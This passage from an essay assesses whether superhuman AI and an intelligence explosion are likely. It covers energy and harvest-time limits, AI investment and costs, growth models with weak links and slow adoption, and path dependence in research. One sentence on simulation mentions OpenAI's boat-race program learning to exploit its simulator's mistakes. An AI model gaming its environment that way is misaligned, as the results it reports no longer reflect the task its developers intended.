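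With enough time, the energy supply could grow a great deal. Forethought calculates that AI could use about 300,000 times as much energy as it does now if solar power on Earth raised the whole economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold and AI's share of it rose 100-fold. That would mean covering much of the planet with solar panels, so the figure is better treated as an upper bound than as a forecast. Over the coming decades, engineering limits the speed of growth in computation much more than its eventual extent. This matters most for premise 4, because having to wait for power stations would make an explosion much slower.

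### One harvest a year

The most important physical limit on a learning machine may be time rather than chips, because some of what it needs to learn hasn't happened yet. Dettmers touches on this when he argues that robots will have little impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Expense is only part of the difficulty, since nobody can record next year's weather this year, however much they spend.

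Suppose a machine has bred a new kind of wheat and wants to know how much more it yields than the old one. The difference varies by about 1 tonne per hectare from plot to plot, because soils differ, and by about 0.5 tonnes from year to year, because the weather does. The typical error of the machine's estimate is then:

error = √(1² / P + 0.5² / W)

P is the total number of plots, and W is the number of separate seasons of weather that the trial has covered.

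| Trial | Typical error, in tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|
| 100 plots for one year | 0.51 |
| 10,000 plots for one year | 0.50 |
| 100 plots a year for five years | 0.23 |
| 100 plots in each of 25 regions with unrelated weather, for one year | 0.10 |

Using a hundred times as many plots in the same place barely reduces the error, because they all get the same weather. Four more years reduce it by more than half. But the last row gives some support to people who expect machines to get around the problem with parallel trials. If the regions differ from one another as much as the years do, one season in many places can reduce the error more than five seasons in one place.

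Real regions share some of their weather, so the benefit would be smaller than this. Some things also take time. A fungus may need several years to overcome the new wheat's resistance, so planting more fields this spring won't show whether it will.

Breeding the wheat is harder to do in parallel. A breeder crosses the best plants, grows their offspring, chooses the best of those and crosses them again. Each round needs the plants from the round before, so ten rounds take ten years at one harvest a year. Greenhouses with long artificial days can produce up to six generations of some wheats in a year, which would cut the ten years to less than two. But greenhouse plants never face a drought or a storm, so the breeder still has to test the final variety outdoors.

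Simulation has the same weakness. AlphaZero could learn chess entirely from simulated games because the rules of chess describe the game completely, but no one has a complete set of rules for a wheat field. A simulated field contains only what its makers have measured or guessed, and a program that trains in it may learn to exploit their mistakes, as OpenAI's program did in the boat race. Still, a fairly good simulation could narrow 10,000 possible crosses to the hundred most promising, and the results from real fields would then improve the simulation.

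Better use of old data can replace some new experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and it often saves biologists months of work on a new protein. This worked only because the answers were already implicit in the data from those earlier experiments.

Machines can also pool their experience in a way that people can't. A million robots that share what they learn gather more than a century of experience in an hour. This should help a great deal with tasks such as gripping and folding, where the result is immediate, but it helps much less when each result takes a year.

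Suppose that breeding a new wheat takes ten years, two spent on planning and analysis and eight on waiting for plants to grow. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need eight years, so the work would go only 1.25 times as fast. If the machine used greenhouses, trials in many regions and good simulations to cut the waiting to three years, the work would go 3.3 times as fast. Further gains in intelligence would then save little time unless they led to faster ways of testing.

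The wait for harvests keeps progress in plant breeding from accelerating without limit, no matter how quickly AI research advances by running its experiments on chips. Human breeders face the same wait, so it doesn't prevent a machine from becoming better than all of them.

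## Do costs and markets set a limit?

A machine that physics allows may still cost more than anyone will pay. Premise 5 therefore holds only if developers raise enough money to keep going until they succeed. This condition is separate from the claim that superhuman AI would make the economy grow at unprecedented speed, though people often confuse the two. Growth could stay ordinary even if developers never ran short of money.

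### The investment loop

AI companies pay for the chips and research behind each new model partly with sales of earlier ones. A more capable model does more of the work that customers want, so it earns more. The companies also rely on investors who hope for far more revenue later, because a data centre has to be built and filled with chips before it earns anything.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Capital spending buys long-lasting assets, in this case mostly data centres and chips, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late.

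The AI laboratories' revenue is less certain. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, at over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that the figure was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion.

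If the chips and buildings last five years on average, the four companies will need about $146 billion a year in revenue just to recover their 2026 spending, before electricity, salaries or any profit. That is more than the two laboratories earn. The comparison is a little unfair, because the four companies also rent computing to thousands of other customers and use it in their own products. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. But some of that revenue is Amazon's own money coming back, since it has invested billions in Anthropic, a large customer of its cloud.

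The companies' finances show signs of strain. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon used up $7.6 billion of cash in the quarter, after generating $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that he saw a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns", but the share price still fell. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash flow would cover. Five of them had already issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, so the loop now depends on lenders as well as customers.

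### Cheaper answers, dearer models

The price of any given AI ability is falling fast. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first test, at an estimated $4,500 per task. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, more than 8,000 times cheaper. This is an extreme case, because developers were aiming at a well-known test and may have trained their models on similar puzzles. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test.

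Building the best model is getting more expensive. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that GPT-4's run had cost about $40 million in chips and energy. The leading companies don't publish what their latest runs cost, so later figures are extrapolations. If costs kept growing at that rate, the largest run would cost about $1.3 billion in 2027, $1 trillion around 2035, and more than the world produces in a year by about 2040.

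Growth in spending on AI training has to slow sometime in the 2030s at the latest. If training a superhuman AI would cost more than a trillion dollars at today's efficiency, developers would have to wait for better algorithms and cheaper chips to bring the price down.

Falling prices also make it harder for developers to earn their money back. If rivals can match a model for a tenth of its cost within a year, its developer has only a few months to charge a premium. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which each innovation replaces the previous one and takes two steps, one that machines can do and one that requires human researchers. As machines get faster at their step, each new product earns money for a shorter time before the next one replaces it. In the limit it earns nothing, so nobody pays for the human step and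 innovation stops.

The result depends on people doing part of the research. If machines did all of it, nobody would have to pay researchers, but somebody would still have to pay for the chips. Governments might do so without expecting a profit, as they did with nuclear weapons.

### If the money stopped

A crash could start if revenue grew more slowly than investors expected. Share prices would fall, lenders would demand higher interest, and the companies would cancel their largest projects. The chips they already own would keep working for some years, but the next generation of models would be late.

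The length of the delay depends mostly on how quickly the price of a given ability keeps falling. Suppose the money for training falls by 90%. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they have done, the smaller budget will buy what the old one did after about two years. That is optimistic, because a crash would also mean fewer researchers and experiments. If efficiency rose by only 50% each year, the wait would be nearly six years.

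Governments and companies cut their support for AI sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after results fell short of what researchers had promised. Recovery took years both times, but the ideas survived. Some researchers kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, and were ready to use cheap graphics chips when they arrived. Similarly, many of the companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt in the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, but others could still use the cable. AI chips would be less useful after a crash, since they go out of date within a few years.

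These cases show why delay is a much weaker objection than prevention. The conclusion that there will be superhuman AI doesn't specify a date, so a ten-year crash wouldn't make it false, though it would do more damage to predictions that name a year. Cost would prevent superhuman AI only if it always stayed higher than anyone was willing to pay. This could happen if efficiency stopped improving and each further gain in ability needed a far more expensive training run. At present, though, the price of a fixed level of ability falls every year, and people will presumably keep wanting the work a superhuman machine could do.

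### The case for explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. At 3%, closer to the usual rate today, doubling takes about 23 years.

Davidson takes the possibility seriously because the growth of world output has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years, even though income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about the last 150. For most of that time, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas about how to produce things. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra workers. If machines could do human work, extra output could again pay for extra workers.

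The new workers would also multiply much faster than people do. Suppose a machine worker costs $50,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owner spends the earnings on more machines, the workforce doubles every year. Wages and prices would soon change, so this couldn't continue exactly as described, but no human population has ever grown nearly that fast.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines this argument alongside nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the possibility that automation will be slow. They think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They are least sure how strongly governments would respond, how severe the physical bottlenecks would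 be and how quickly automation could happen.

### Weak links

Many economists think the bottlenecks would hold growth down even if machines became brilliant at most things. Aghion and his co-authors build on William Baumol's observation that industries with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. In the standard example, farmers became so productive that food got cheap, and people now spend most of their money on other things, such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. Overall growth then depends on the things that are essential but hard to improve.

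The model treats output as a combination of tasks. With two tasks of equal importance, it is:

Y = (½ · X₁^ρ + ½ · X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

- Y is total output.
- X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task that get done.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂). Suppose the tasks are designing houses and building them, and X₁ and X₂ both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Making design ten times as productive raises Y to 1.82, and making it a thousand times as productive raises Y to just under 2. Even infinitely productive designers would only raise Y to 2, and only faster building could raise it further.

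The doubling assumes that the designers don't change jobs. If there were as many designers as builders, and the designers all became equally good builders, X₂ would double and output would quadruple, but this gain would still happen only once.

With many tasks, the gain in output depends on how many of them machines take over and how easily one task can substitute for another. The next table shows how output changes when machines become infinitely productive at some share of the tasks and people's productivity at the rest stays the same.

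| Share of tasks | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones uses the lower elasticity of substitution (σ), 0.2. At that elasticity, infinite productivity at 99% of all tasks only about triples output. If σ were above 1, people could replace building with more design, and output would have no limit even with half the tasks automated. But design can't fully replace building, because people need physical houses to live in.

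A task can improve enormously without transforming economic growth. Aghion and colleagues calculate that computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet growth didn't accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get.

However, explosive growth is still possible in their model. If machines take over every research task, income can become infinite in a finite time, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If σ is exactly 1, automating a large enough share of the tasks is sufficient. A superintelligent machine might also find ways to speed up the physical tasks. The explosion therefore depends on whether there remains an essential task that neither people nor machines can get much better at.

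### How long before the last link goes?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to estimate how long the weak links would last. They first consider what would have happened if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their machines. Those businesses would have lost 87% of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023. Most of the gains therefore came from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines on tasks already automated.

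They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes and the model reaches infinite income in about 2060. Even in that case, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

The numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary, and they measured the spread of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industries had automated each year, a step they call heroic. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimated that the acceleration would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, concluded from the same paper that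 an explosion might not become visible until after 2100.

The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about how much weak links will hold back growth, and expects growth to reach at least 30%. In Jones's model, machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate based on a century of history. At that rate, people would still be doing half of today's human tasks in 34 years. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and suspects that the disagreement is over how general AI's abilities will be.

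This is the main point in dispute, and the historical rate can't settle it, because past machines each did one kind of thing and every new task needed its own invention. Superhuman AI could do most intellectual work, which would remove a great many weak links within a few years. If premises 2 and 3 are true, a forecast that assumes 2% a year doesn't apply to superhuman AI.

But how impressive the automated tasks are doesn't affect the formula's result. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that nearly all of the weak links must be automated before growth accelerates much. If machines did all the world's intellectual work, people would still have to do the bricklaying, plumbing, nursing and harvesting. A 30% growth rate requires robots that can do these jobs cheaply, and enough energy and materials for them to work with.

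### Testing for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) proposed six tests that check economic statistics for early signs of an explosion. He divided the economy into information and everything else. If information can easily replace labour and materials, ever cheaper computing should take over a growing share of production, and growth should rise without limit. If it can't, computing will eventually become so cheap that further improvements make no difference.

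He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, which is a different event from an intelligence explosion. His results for the United States were:

| What a singularity would bring | Result | When, on the present trend |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | Around 2100, give or take 20 years |
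| Capital grows ever faster compared with output | No | |
| Computers, software and similar assets make up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | More than 100 years away |
| Other industries show hidden productivity gains from computing | No | |

The productivity result was the clearest. American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s, and between 2000 and 2014 it averaged about 1% a year. Nordhaus also considered whether official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology, and found some evidence that they do for products such as mobile phones. But if computing were improving much faster than the statistics showed, industries that use computers should have become more productive too, and generally they hadn't. In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021) still tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near.

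These tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by about 2014, but they are much weaker as forecasts. The two dates come from assuming that slow trends continue in a straight line, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they will accelerate. In Nordhaus's own simulation, computing capital improves by 10% a year and replaces labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1.25. Growth stays unremarkable for decades and exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years, so the tests would find little sign of an explosion if applied early on.

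The data also end before large language models existed. The test for computing's share of capital was meant to catch changes like the capital spending of more than $700 billion a year by four companies, about triple what they spent in 2024. But a boom in data centres would push that test towards a positive result even if the data centres turned out to be a waste of money, so the productivity test matters more.

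### Slow adoption

Even useful inventions take time to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this delay. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products that use them, and changing how people and organisations work. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how work moved through them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

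The adoption figures for ordinary businesses fit this view fairly well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, had risen from 18% to 22% over eight months. If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%. It could take less time, because new technologies often spread faster after the early stage. The share also includes both firms that use AI only to write an occasional email and firms that have rebuilt their whole business around it.

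Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 account from MIT Sloan. Downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

The weak-link formula can roughly reproduce the gap. If σ is 0.5 and writing code accounts for about 36% of the work behind a release, then 2.8 times as much coding gives 1.3 times as many releases. Infinitely fast coding would give only about 1.6 times as many. These values are illustrative, and much of the extra code may have been worthless. But the formula could help explain why a programmer can feel several times more productive while customers notice very little.

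There are two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. First, people can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganise anything, so much of the adoption may be informal and hard to count. Second, sufficiently capable AI could do some of the adapting itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. If a machine could learn a job as a new employee does, by reading the documents and asking colleagues, the firm would have to change much less to use it. Software releases would then rise as AI took over testing and planning too.

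Neither reply removes all of the delay. A hospital that buys a superhuman diagnostic system still has to run trials, settle who is liable for mistakes and win its patients' trust. AI could speed up some of this, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take at least five years.

### Building it without getting rich

A bottleneck in the economy isn't necessarily a bottleneck in AI research. A shortage of plumbers, for example, can limit how fast a country builds houses without slowing work on learning algorithms. Bottlenecks within AI research could still stop it, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or tasks that only people can do. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the claim he targets, that machine intelligence will explode, from the weaker economic claims that Nordhaus examines.

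AI developers need paying customers, but they don't need explosive economic growth to get them. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so AI companies that captured 1% of it would take in more than $1 trillion, roughly what Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend in 2027. They could earn that by replacing work that people already pay for, while the economy grew at 3%.

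Slow adoption is a bigger threat to them, because a company that borrows heavily in 2026 can't wait until 2050 for hospitals and law firms to change how they work. Revenue that arrived too late would cause the kind of crash described above, and probably a delay of some years.

So weak links and slow adoption are good reasons to doubt that superhuman AI would quickly make everyone rich, but not to doubt that it will exist or that an intelligence explosion could happen. A machine that settled every open problem in mathematics would be far beyond any human mathematician, yet the economy might grow no faster that year than the year before.

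## Does research have to arrive there?

Superhuman AI could be physically possible and affordable without anyone ever working out how to build it. Premises 2 and 3 imply only that a workable method exists. The historical part of premise 5 adds that researchers will eventually find one. The usual reason to doubt this is path dependence, the influence of early, partly accidental choices on which technologies later become dominant.

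### How a small lead becomes permanent

Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because manufacturers learn from experience and other businesses adapt. Economists call this increasing returns. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out how it affects a contest between two new technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Each has to replace an old machine, so each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For a buyer who prefers A:

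value of A = a + r · n_A

value of B = b + r · n_B

- a and b are what A and B are worth to this buyer before anyone has adopted either.
- n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each.
- r is the value that each earlier adopter adds.

Suppose a is £1,000, b is £650 and r is £100, and the other buyers have the opposite preference, valuing A at £650 and B at £1,000. The first buyer happens to prefer A, the second prefers B, and the next four prefer A. A now has five adopters and B has one. The seventh buyer prefers B, but A is worth £650 + £500 = £1,150 to them and B only £1,000 + £100 = £1,100. They choose A, and so does everyone who comes later.

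Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like a running score of coin tosses. One side will almost certainly get four ahead eventually, after 16 buyers on average, and each side is equally likely to get there first. An observer who knew every buyer's tastes but not the order of their arrival couldn't predict the winner. Stronger preferences change only the odds. If A's supporters preferred it by £750, they would switch to B only when B was eight ahead, and A would win two times out of three.

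The winner can also be the worse technology in the long run. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and each adoption of a technology raises its value, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. The first buyer takes A, and so do all the others. After ten adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 38 if the same ten people had bought it. But the eleventh buyer is choosing between A at 20 and an untried B at 8.

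Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way. Petrol took a small lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, and large manufacturers switched to it. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a petrol engine and cost no more to fuel.

Lock-in doesn't always happen. If the gains from adoption run out, both technologies can survive. Arthur's buyers all have to buy something, so chance affects only whether A or B wins, not whether people get a machine that does the job, just as there would still have been cars if steam had won.

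### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, brought a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The title is her term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never completed it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to use them.

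Hooker thinks that specialised AI chips make such lotteries more likely. Capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects in images better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips built for multiplying grids of numbers. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, whose success could lead companies to neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then repeatedly refines it. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for a new kind of chip helps to create a market for it.

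Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether a losing idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks may have lost because of the chips, or they may just not be very good.

### The long wait for neural networks

Hooker's main example is neural networks, and their history is long enough to ask at several points what would otherwise have happened.

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine with a single layer of adjustable weights. It adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such machines can't do. For example, no perceptron can switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each input alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it too. A network with an extra layer between its inputs and output can do this, but few people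 knew how to train one. Support for neural networks dwindled, though most funders already preferred symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written logical rules.

More support in 1969 would not have produced modern AI in the 1970s. The network that made the breakthrough in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The fastest computers of 1970 performed roughly 10 million operations a second, so training it would have taken about 1,600 years. By 1997, the fastest supercomputer could have done the work in about six days, if anyone had been willing to lend it and a large enough collection of labelled photographs had existed. The loss of support may therefore have delayed the breakthrough by up to fifteen years, but hardly by forty.

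Backpropagation trains networks with many layers by working backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and lists reinventions in 1976 and 1988 (the last is a reprint of a 1986 paper). This is good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. It also shows that an invention can have little effect for decades if nobody has the hardware to exploit it.

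Graphics chips eventually provided that hardware. Engineers had developed them for video games and animation, and in the 2000s researchers found that they were also good at the arithmetic in neural networks. Hooker calls this a fluke, but her own example suggests that the work was possible without graphics chips, only much more expensive. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. If graphics chips did ten times as much for the money, and ordinary chips doubled in value for money every two years, a world without video games would have been about seven years behind.

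The breakthrough came in the 2012 ImageNet contest. A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton left the right label out of its five guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. If they hadn't entered, another group would probably have done something similar within a few years, since Dan Cireșan and colleagues had already published fast image networks for graphics chips in 2011.

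The case of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is harder to judge. Earlier language networks read one word after another, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips very well. Other designs might have worked too. Mamba, a 2023 design that reads in sequence, matched transformers in its inventors' tests, but those tests only went up to about three billion weights, so we can't tell how well it would have worked at a much larger scale. Its inventors also already knew what transformers could do, so we can't tell whether anyone would have found Mamba if transformers hadn't come first.

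### Twin discoveries

People who think technology follows a fixed course often point out that inventors keep having the same idea at the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 examples and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton stated these conditions more fully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. His account leaves open whether the knowledge and tools will accumulate and whether enough people will work on the right problem.

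A list of coincidences also can't show how common they are. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to count:

| Field | Share of work that others did independently at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and natural science, 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | 2.9% of proteins |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | 0.02% of successful applications at most |

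If someone abandons an idea and there is a constant 3% chance each year that another person publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so is 54% after twenty years and 5% after a century. At this low rate, the idea will probably be rediscovered eventually, but the date is very uncertain. At 0.1% a year, however, it would probably remain undiscovered for centuries.

Most of these papers and patents matter little, and New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people know will be big. Superhuman AI is such an idea, and thousands of researchers are pursuing it.

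But twin discoveries may show only that the inventors had the same tools and problems, not that the discovery had to happen. Wars provide a test, because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the topics that the two sides worked on drifted further apart each year. The Cold War had similar effects on mathematics. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Many twin discoveries therefore seem to depend on shared tools and problems. For example, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* notes that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Both men worked for American companies that made the same kinds of transistor.

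OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, and other laboratories soon followed. The leading laboratories read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff. Their convergence is good evidence that AI development would continue without any one of them, but poor evidence that they are on a path to superhuman AI, because laboratories that copy one another can all get stuck at the same point.

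### "Discovered, not forged"

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest recent case that technology follows a fixed course. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They argue that the tree of possible technologies is "discovered, not forged", and that whatever people choose, much the same inventions will appear, in much the same order and by similar routes.

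People who argue that discoveries are inevitable cite civilisations that had no contact, as well as twin discoveries. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, cities on a grid, a concept of zero, tax officials and a professional army. This is better evidence than the telephone or the jet engine, because the two societies hadn't shared tools or ideas for more than 10,000 years. The Americas come close to a second run of history, which Kevin Kelly writes in *Progression of the Inevitable* would be needed for a convincing proof of inevitability.

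In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies that the second run came out differently. He points out that people in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though they built long, paved roads. The Incas had llamas, but loaded them instead of hitching them to carts. These examples weaken the claim that technologies arrive in the same order and the same way. They do less to weaken the claim that useful technologies arrive eventually, since the Spanish came before anyone could see whether the Aztecs would have built carts.

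The larger problem is that the second run, in the Americas, ended when Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. Farming, writing and states arose independently several times, but the steam engine and the electrical industry spread around the world before any isolated society could invent them again, so we have only one history of the technologies that led to AI.

The engineering writer Brian Potter asked Anthropic's Claude how early each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared. Claude's earliest plausible date was within fifty years of the real one for 107 of 166 inventions (64%), according to figures quoted by (Roughly) Daily. Aeroplanes needed a light, powerful engine, so they could hardly have flown before the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete among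 the inventions that came much later than they could have.

A language model's estimates are weak evidence on a question this difficult. The Roots of Progress warns that anyone who says an invention could have come much earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process it needed. The list also contains only things that somebody invented, so it can show that most successful inventions arrived fairly promptly, but not how many possible inventions nobody has made.

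In one example from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model soon after, in 2022, but the transformer already existed by 2020, and so did evidence that larger models would work better. The example therefore shows how fast a company can act when it knows roughly what to build. When nobody knows what to build, a strong incentive ensures only that people look for an answer. Governments have wanted fusion power since the 1950s, for example, but no power station sells it yet.

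Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people failed to develop must not have offered a decisive advantage. This criticism is fair unless they name the decisive technologies in advance. They have named superhuman AI, which makes their prediction clear enough, but it can't be proven wrong without a deadline. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that they ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. This objection concerns deliberate restraint more than discovery.

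### Date, method and outcome

People in this dispute often conflate three things that could have gone differently: when superhuman AI arrives (the date), how people build it (the method), and whether it arrives at all (the outcome).

Drago's best examples are about when general intelligence will arrive. Google chose to publish the transformer paper, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. He thinks these choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Even if he is right, he doesn't show that it would never have come without them. Video games and the lost support for neural networks also mostly affected the date. Arthur's model and Hooker's lottery are mainly about which method people adopt.

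An outcome can be nearly certain even when its date and method are uncertain. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, gives a political example. Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but the United States left early and fast, Canada and Australia left slowly, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths. The reply rightly argues from this that the path matters, but the example also shows that different paths can lead to the same outcome.

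Suppose there are five ways to build superhuman AI, and researchers have an even chance of making each one work within a century. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, although nobody could say in advance which. So even if the transformer beat its alternatives by luck, that is little evidence that superhuman AI depends on luck. But if all five ways require the same missing idea, and researchers have only an even chance of finding it, the probability can't be higher than 50%. A sceptic about superhuman AI therefore has to show that the alternatives would fail too, or that nobody would try them.

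### A method that stalls

The second, more serious possibility is that researchers settle on a method that can't reach superhuman AI, while the methods that could reach it get too little money for anyone to show that they work. Sutton's opinion that language models are a dead end would fit this possibility, as would Erden's argument in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) that today's networks have built-in limits. When a network trains on a new task, the changes to its weights tend to destroy what it learned about the old one. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but the number of old examples keeps growing. Erden also thinks that nobody can understand such networks well enough to take them apart and improve the pieces.

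The first of these limits is real, but developers have found ways around it. On ARC-AGI-3, models learned new games by keeping notes instead of changing their weights, so they didn't overwrite what they had already learned. Notes may not be enough for years of learning, though. Erden proposes a different design, based on how embryos develop, which he thinks could make a singularity a realistic prospect.

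A natural reply to the fear of a stall is that people would notice. Scores would stop rising, investors would lose patience, and ambitious researchers would try something else. FindLaw's account of lock-in supports this. On that account, lock-in requires that a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching isn't too expensive, so someone could make a fortune by switching. The history of AI also offers some support, since researchers gradually moved to statistical methods and later to neural networks after symbolic AI disappointed its backers in the late 1980s.

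That history also shows how slow the correction can be. Much of the money left AI altogether before any of it reached the few university groups still working on neural networks. An alternative that needs a new kind of chip would be harder to sustain. Hooker describes how several companies and laboratories built special computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but the projects failed because too few customers wanted them. Asking for a known alternative is also circular, since people may not know of one because nobody paid for the research.

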